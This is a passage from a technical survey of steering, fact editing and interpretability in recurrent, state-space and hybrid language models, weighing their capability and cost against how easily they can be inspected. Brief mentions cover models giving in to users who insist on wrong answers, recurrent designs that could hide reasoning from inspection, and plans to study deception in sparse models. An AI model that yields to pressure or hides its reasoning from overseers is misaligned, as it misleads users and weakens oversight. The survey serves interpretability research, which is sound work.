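The choice of formula can also reverse the comparison between architectures. With the guarded edit, Pythia was the hardest model to steer through the residual stream. A third formula, which swaps the amounts of the two words in the activation, steered Pythia successfully 61% of the time and the other models only 19% to 36%. A study that tried only one formula could have attributed to architecture a difference that came from the formula. The edits also differed in size, and Wang and Reid warn that their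 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Changing a word or changing the reasoning

Making a model produce the word "Brazil" is a limited form of control. A harder test is whether the model reasons with the edited concept. If a question requires it to think of Brazil and then name the language spoken there, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. With the guarded edit, the models gave the requested answer this often on 90 such questions:

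| Model | No edit | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia | 2 | 2 | – | – |

The models often wrote the inserted concept itself instead of using it to work out the answer. For example, when an edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer was "Isaac", so "Newton" counted as a failure. The edits that best produced a chosen word were therefore poor at redirecting the model's reasoning.

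Mamba-3 is an exception, because only the state edit worked and adding the residual edit removed the effect. The state can evidently offer control that the residual stream does not, but this happened in one small model and on fewer than a fifth of the questions. Some of the failures may also be due to the models being weak. Even without edits, they answered only 19 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly. With the usual edit to its residual stream, Nemotron gave the requested answer 31 times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, reported a figure of 47 for the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

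In one other test, inserting a new concept worked much better in the state than in the residual stream. Wang and Reid injected a word's direction at eight times the usual activation size while the model read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. They also supplied the beginning of the answer, so the model only had to name the word. Nemotron named it in 93 of 99 trials when they injected it into the state, and in none when they injected it into the residual stream. Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials with the state and 6 of 101 with the residual stream. The two older Mamba models almost always failed, so the result doesn't hold for recurrent models in general.

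In transformers, steering often works in the layers where a concept is easy to read. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.93 between ease of reading and steering success, across 12 combinations of model and type of concept. It also reports results from reading the layers of Mamba and RWKV, but leaves steering those models to future work.

Wang and Reid's results for Mamba-2 suggest that the rule may not carry over to recurrent states. They tested whether the lens could recover concepts that a model needs but doesn't write, such as Seattle in a question about "the US state where the Space Needle is located". Mamba-2's state was easier to read than its residual stream on all six types of problem. In this example, Seattle dropped out of the lens's top 100 words for the residual stream partway through the question but stayed in first place in one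 layer's state. Although the state was easier to read, editing it redirected the answer only twice in 90 attempts. When the researchers removed up to ten of the most prominent word directions from the state at every token in 33 layers, the model still answered all 37 questions that it had previously got right. The model may have used other copies of the information, as in Jiang's deletion experiments.

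### Controlling what enters the state

Researchers can also change how strongly each token writes to the state, rather than editing the state afterwards. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tried this on RWKV-6 by scaling the writes at tokens that mark tests in program code. Blocking these writes had affected Python more than Rust, which correctly predicted that scaling them would too. Scaling attention weights in transformers also affected Python more than Rust.

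*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger models, including hybrids. The method is meant to make models resist users who insist on a wrong answer while still accepting new information from a supplied text. The model first quotes the parts of the prompt that contain pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. While it answers, attention layers give less weight to the pressure tokens and more to the relevant information.

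The recurrent layers in the hybrids are a form of DeltaNet. He and colleagues change its gate β, the strength with which each token corrects the memory, to

β_new = αβ for tokens that contain pressure

β_new = β + ρ(1 − β) for tokens that contain information

With the settings for Qwen3.5-9B (α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5), a gate of 0.6 falls to 0.18 for pressure and rises to 0.8 for information. The researchers change the gates only while the model reads the prompt, and the state carries the effect into the answer.

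They scored each model by how often it accepted the supplied information minus how often it gave in to the user, in percentage points. They also tested the steering method that Paulo and colleagues had used, which makes this one of the few studies to apply the same method to large hybrids and transformers:

| Model | Design | No steering | Average-difference vector | Token weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
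| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 21.0 | 19.5 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hybrid | 26.1 | 17.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Attention only | 18.9 | 26.0 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Attention only | 44.3 | 39.6 | 58.1 |

Token weighting improved every model. The hybrids gained 35 and 28 points and the attention-only models gained 31 and 14, but the models differ in so many ways that this isn't evidence of an advantage for hybrids. Average-difference vectors helped only Qwen2.5-14B. Applying the same token weighting to random tokens in Qwen3.5-9B lowered its score to 11.8, so the gain depended on which tokens were weighted.

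It's unclear how much of the improvement in the hybrids came from the recurrent state. When He and colleagues turned off the boost to the information gates in Qwen3.5-9B but kept the rest of the steering, the model accepted the supplied information 59.3% of the time in prompts without pressure. The figure was 62.1% at the usual setting, 67.6% at the strongest and 57.1% without any steering. When the prompt contained pressure, the model accepted the information 59.9% of the time without the boost, 58.2% at the usual setting and 62.6% at the strongest, compared with 44.0% without steering, so most of the gain under pressure remained without the boost. The strength tests always reduced the weight of pressure by the same factor in both kinds of layer, so they can't show how much the reduction in the recurrent layers contributed.

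### Scaling a bottleneck

To steer Mamba, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for a place in the model where too much information passes through too few channels, then multiplied selected activations there by a constant. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task.

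Their main model was Mamba-130M, and they focused on layer 20 because several measures showed an unusual peak there. They divided the layer's activity into 768 parts, which they call subspaces, and selected the 668 that varied most with the input. They then set each of these to zero in turn. For 435 of them, this lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2%, and they multiplied those by 5. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made little difference, by 2. The intervention therefore changed 590 of the 768 subspaces (77%), which is too many to count as a narrow bottleneck.

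The evidence for the mechanism is also inconsistent. Removing the selected group altogether raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, and removing all of layer 20 raised it to 77.0%. If both amplifying and deleting the same activity help, it is hard to say what the activity was doing. Sunku Mohan and colleagues suggest that the layer concentrates information too much, so that either change relieves the problem. But the search for the best multiplier doesn't show a smooth effect:

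| Multiplier | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 47.4% |
| 3 | 46.0% |
| 5 | 48.5% |
| 10 | 47.0% |

A multiplier of 5 raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, while a multiplier of 1.5 lowered it by 4. This pattern is irregular, so noise may explain part of the gain. In one place, the paper reports that steering improved results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, more than on any other benchmark, but elsewhere it gives a score of 72.5% both with and without steering.

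Even if the improvement is real, it isn't the kind of control that matters for safety. The multipliers are meant to make the model more accurate in general, and can't be used to choose between a cautious answer and a reckless one. The repair of the Sokoban network also used a multiplier, but the researchers had worked out which weights to strengthen and predicted what would change.

### Changing a fact permanently

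An edit to the state lasts only as long as the state retains it, and disappears when a new text begins. To change a fact permanently, researchers have to edit the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested whether ROME, a method developed for transformers, could make such edits in Mamba-2.8B.

ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", it takes the matrix's input at the last token of the name as the key k. It then searches for an output v that would make the model answer "England". In its simplest form, the change to the weights is

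W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

so that W_new k = v. This is the same correction that DeltaNet makes to its state at each token, but here it is permanent. The full method also tries to limit changes to other facts, so that Joe Biden, for instance, remains President of the United States.

Researchers usually make this edit in a transformer's MLP layers. Mamba has none, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing three other matrices, using 2,000 facts. One feeds the convolution and the recurrence, one computes the gate, and one maps the layer's output back to the residual stream. They counted an edit as effective if it made the new answer more likely than the old one, and they also tested rephrased questions and related facts. Edits to all three matrices worked well in a range of early and middle layers, as did the corresponding edits in Pythia-2.8B.

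Editing the output matrix, which acts after the layer has read its state, was the most effective way to change a fact overall. Edits to the matrix that feeds the recurrence often failed on rephrased questions when made in early layers. Editing the gate was unreliable at some middle layers, although the gate had seemed a natural place for stored facts because, like a transformer's MLP, it doesn't pass information between tokens.

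## What explicit-state models cost in capability, and who builds them

Researchers can edit facts in Mamba about as well as in Pythia, but few developers would choose an architecture for that reason. They care more about what a model can do and what it costs to run. A recurrent model needs the same memory and time for each new token regardless of the text's length, while a transformer's cache grows with it. But the recurrent model is worse at repeating exactly what it has read.

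### How much text a fixed state can hold

Some loss is unavoidable. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, and if two texts leave a model in the same state, it will continue both in the same way. It can therefore distinguish at most 2^b histories. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied this argument to copying. A model reads a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols and then has to write it out again. There are D^L possible strings and at most 2^b possible copies, so

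error ≥ 1 − 2^b / D^L

A 10-bit state can take 1,024 values, but there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so a model with this state could copy at most 5.8% of them.

Mamba-130M's state has 589,824 numbers, or 9.4 million bits if each number has 16 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so by the counting argument, the model could copy up to about 600,000 tokens. In practice, recurrent models fail to copy far shorter texts, so something other than the size of the state usually limits them first.

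Jelassi and colleagues found such failures when they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters, but Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer. The best transformer was still nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

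The transformer probably copied by finding an earlier occurrence of the last n letters and writing whatever came next, which is induction with a longer match. This fails only if the same n letters occur twice. In a random string of L letters drawn from an alphabet of D letters, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n, which is less than 1% for 300 letters and n = 5. When the researchers repeated sequences of five or more letters, the transformer's accuracy fell, as expected if it copies this way.

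Language models trained on ordinary text showed the same weakness. When asked for one number from a phone book with at least 70 entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text.

In a related lookup task, recurrent models handled strings much longer than those they had trained on when the question came first, because they could store the question and ignore everything irrelevant to it. When the question came last, they had to store anything that might be relevant, and they did poorly.

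### A weakness in a few heads

In larger models, much of the capability gap between recurrent models and transformers comes from a small part of the network. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) examines MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. A model has to work out which option is right, then retrieve that option's letter from the prompt and give it as the answer.

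Transformers and recurrent models both did this in two stages. A "gather" head collects each option into the last token of its line, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer picks out the relevant line. Disabling one of these heads in a cut-down version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B reduced the score from 66% to about 25%, the level of random guessing, but hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge.

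Recurrent models are worse at the second stage because their hidden attention spreads onto neighbouring tokens. To measure the effect, Bick and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and combined these layers into a model. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Restoring one of Llama's attention heads raised the MMLU score to 44%, and restoring the whole layer containing that head raised it to 50%. Restoring most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

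This is fairly encouraging for inspection, because an investigator who wants to know why a recurrent model failed to find something in its prompt may need to examine only a few heads. But it also means that a developer can fix much of the weakness by adding a little attention to the model, and so has little reason to keep it purely recurrent.

### Training both designs alike

In the most thorough recent comparison, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of the same web text. The recurrent models used Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet (the delta rule with decay) or gated linear attention, which lets the old memory decay and adds each new pair. Half the models also had Canon layers, small convolutions that mix each token with the three before it at several points in the network.

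Standard benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense. To test recall, Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences giving people's birth years, scattered them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. These are the results for models with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | Questions about a supplied passage | Birth years, with 2,000 tokens of other text |
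|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 64.7 | above 97% |
| Transformer with Canon | 67.7 | 64.8 | above 97% |
| Gated linear attention with Canon | 68.0 | 61.7 | 66.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet with Canon | 68.2 | 62.1 | 68.2% |

The recurrent models fell behind the transformers when other text was added. Without any other text (the first column), every model recalled the birth years at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of other text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but the recurrent models with 8 billion parameters fell to between 95% and 98%, and one of the smallest recurrent models fell to 72.5%. At 4,000 tokens, about six pages, the best large recurrent model got half of the birth years right, while the transformer with Canon got 94.6%.

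The state was easily large enough for five names and years, with about a million numbers in each layer of the largest models. Allen-Zhu therefore thinks the models had not learned what to keep, and doesn't rule out that much longer training or better data would solve the problem. The common "needle in a haystack" test doesn't reveal this problem because the hidden sentence, typically about a "special magic number", stands out from the rest of the text. Every model scored at least 99.4% on that test at 500 tokens.

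In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu, however, the recurrent models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers. Their update rules mattered less once Canon layers were added. Without these layers, Gated DeltaNet was ahead of gated linear attention at every size, but with them the two were within 0.3 points of each other on the standard benchmarks. The delta rule's correction term makes inspection easier, but a developer who adds Canon layers may see no need for it. More of the mixing between tokens would then happen in convolutions, outside the state.

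### What recurrence could add

A network that updates a state should be good at following things that change. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a game in which Gemini 3 Fast was asked to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60 and 41, then contradicted itself by answering "higher" to 70. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and a transformer can avoid them by checking its earlier answers, but nothing in its design maintains a hidden number from one turn to the next.

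Mozer and colleagues attribute such failures to the transformer's limited number of layers, which is also why it has to write out long calculations. They consider writing out steps inefficient for things people track without effort.

Linear updates like Mamba's are too restricted to track an arbitrary changing state. Doing so requires each update to wait for the previous one, so developers can't process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. The recurrent designs that could be most capable, and could also hide the most reasoning, are therefore slow to train.

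### Turning a transformer into Mamba

Developers don't have to train a recurrent model from scratch. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Apple converted Pythia-1B into a version of Mamba with no attention layers. They used distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one.

Attention compares a query with a key through exp(q · k), so it needs every key separately. The first stage of the conversion trains a function φ so that φ(q) · φ(k) can do the same job. Leaving out normalisation, the output is then

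Σ_s (φ(q_t) · φ(k_s)) v_s = (Σ_s v_s φ(k_s)ᵀ) φ(q_t)

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve the query, so it can serve as the matrix memory of linear attention. In the second stage, the researchers copy the result into a Mamba layer that at first forgets nothing. They then train the whole model except its embeddings, so it learns when to forget and how to use Mamba's convolution and gate.

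The conversion used 10 billion tokens, about 3% of what Pythia had trained on. The converted model reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for Pythia. This small gap probably understates the capability lost, because the converted model had just trained on text from the same collection as the test, while Pythia had trained on a broader mix. Attempts to train a Mamba directly from Pythia, without the first stage, ended with perplexities above 100.

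Other tests support this reading. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.7% on Lambada, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage. That word appears earlier in about 80% of the passages, so Lambada is largely a test of recall. Scores also fell by about five points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The new model did slightly better than the original on three other benchmarks.

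Moudgil and colleagues also measured what the conversion saves. The next table gives the memory each text needs and the highest speed either model reached on one GPU when processing up to 32 texts at once:

| Tokens in the prompt | Memory, converted model | Memory, Pythia-1B | Tokens per second, converted model | Tokens per second, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 MiB | 128 MiB | 860 | 1,313 |
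| 2,000 | 32 MiB | 256 MiB | 856 | 746 |
| 4,000 | 32 MiB | 512 MiB | 849 | 361 |
| 16,000 | 32 MiB | 2,048 MiB | 850 | 100 |

At 16,000 tokens, the recurrent model was 8.5 times as fast, because the GPU's memory could hold many more texts at once. With one text, Pythia was still about twice as fast, at 54 tokens per second against 25. The recurrent model's advantage therefore matters most to a company that serves many users with long documents.

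Interpretability researchers could also use such pairs of models to test whether replacing the cache with a state makes the same knowledge easier or harder to find. The converted model starts with the original's weights outside the attention layers, so the two should have more in common than separately trained Mamba and Pythia models.

### Who builds them

As of December 2026, most large models with recurrent layers are hybrids. The proportion of attention varies, as a few open models illustrate:

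| Model | Developer | Recurrent layer | Layers with attention | Share of layers without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 16 of 64 | 75% |
| Zamba2-7B | Zyphra | Mamba-2 | 13 of 81 | 84% |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1B and 7B | IBM | Mamba-2 | 4 of 40 | 90% |

The figures for Qwen and Granite come from *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), and those for Zamba2 come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The second paper tested public hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen3.5 model. It also covers Moonshot's Kimi Linear, which replaces most of its attention layers with a variant of DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which combines Mamba-2 with attention.

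Moonshot's Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest of the 102 models in Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* as of September 2026. The list appears to include only one purely recurrent language model, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. Falcon Mamba and Allen-Zhu's largest recurrent models are about the same size as xLSTM. Purely recurrent models can compete on standard benchmarks at 7 or 8 billion parameters, but nobody appears to have released one with hundreds of billions.

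Hybrids seem to give up little capability for their efficiency. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that they often match or outperform models that use only attention. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention beat both pure designs. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) cites work suggesting that hybrids can also compute more, and improve more efficiently with scale, than either design alone.

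Researchers now test even new recurrent layers in hybrid models. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) compares its own design with Mamba-3 (the latest Mamba) and several forms of DeltaNet, training each one alone and alongside attention layers limited to the last 2,048 tokens. This limit keeps total memory constant, so a model can use attention and still have a fixed-size state. That state includes the cache for the last 2,048 tokens, which an investigator would also have to examine.

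Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether the most capable systems contain recurrent layers.

### Inspecting a hybrid

In a hybrid, one operation can depend on both attention and recurrent layers. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. The model first retrieved the answer at layer 19, an attention layer, but the three recurrent layers just before it determined what that layer looked up.

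The researchers demonstrated this with two prompts that contained the same list but asked about different keys. They copied the output of those three layers at the last token from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the recurrent state also redirected the answer. An investigator would therefore need to examine both the attention, to see which entry the model looked up, and the state, to see what made it choose that entry.

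Removing parts of a model can be misleading here too. When the researchers removed the three layers, attention to the correct entry at layer 19 fell from 83% to 6%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers made up for the loss. In a smaller Qwen model with fewer backups, accuracy fell to 13%.

Tools may carry over between hybrids. Zeng and colleagues replaced recurrent layers in Granite, which uses Mamba-2, with the corresponding layers from Qwen, which uses Gated DeltaNet. Without updates to either model's weights, Granite found the right value 92% to 94% of the time. The task is simple, but the result suggests that different recurrent layers can learn much the same role.

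Developers don't choose hybrids to make inspection easier. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) presents a method for converting transformers into hybrids, which involves choosing which layers keep their attention. For a model with 32 layers that keeps attention in eight, there are about 10.5 million possible choices. The method looks for the one that performs best on benchmarks after further training, without considering how easy the result is to inspect. If making models easier to inspect reduced performance only slightly, developers could add ease of inspection as a second criterion, but someone would first have to measure it.

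### Paying for legibility with sparse weights

Sparse weights make a transformer easier to read but require a great deal of computing power, whereas recurrent layers save computing power and may or may not make a model easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually keeping fewer until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. At that level, a unit that could read from 2,048 channels would have about two connections on average.

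They measured legibility on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well, and counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

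The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit counts nested brackets. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. From this, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would lose track of nesting in long lists. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

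Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Allen-Zhu estimates that training one model with 8 billion parameters costs roughly $100,000. If the same ratio applied at that size, an equally capable sparse model would cost $10 million to $100 million to train. Gao's team at OpenAI doesn't expect the method to produce frontier models, but hopes to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, and to train sparse models that mirror part of an ordinary model's behaviour, such as deception.

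Later results confirm that weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, but haven't removed their loss in capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether a short description could predict when deleting a single weight would matter. On text not used to write them, the descriptions predicted this reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still lack a simple explanation.

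*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained larger sparse models, with about 416 million parameters, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. But at most 90% of their weights were zero, so at least about 42 million were nonzero. Barez and colleagues say it is still difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing legibility.

Limiting the number of active units may require fewer resources. The main model in *Sparse Transformer* has 8,192 units in each MLP layer but lets only eight be active at a time. Its units scored 0.866 on the automatic legibility measure, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well with an eighth as many units per layer. For 14 of the 15 further predictions they examined, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 units that reproduced the model's output almost completely.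 Making the MLP layers eight times as wide is a much smaller burden than using 100 times the computation, but the model has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.
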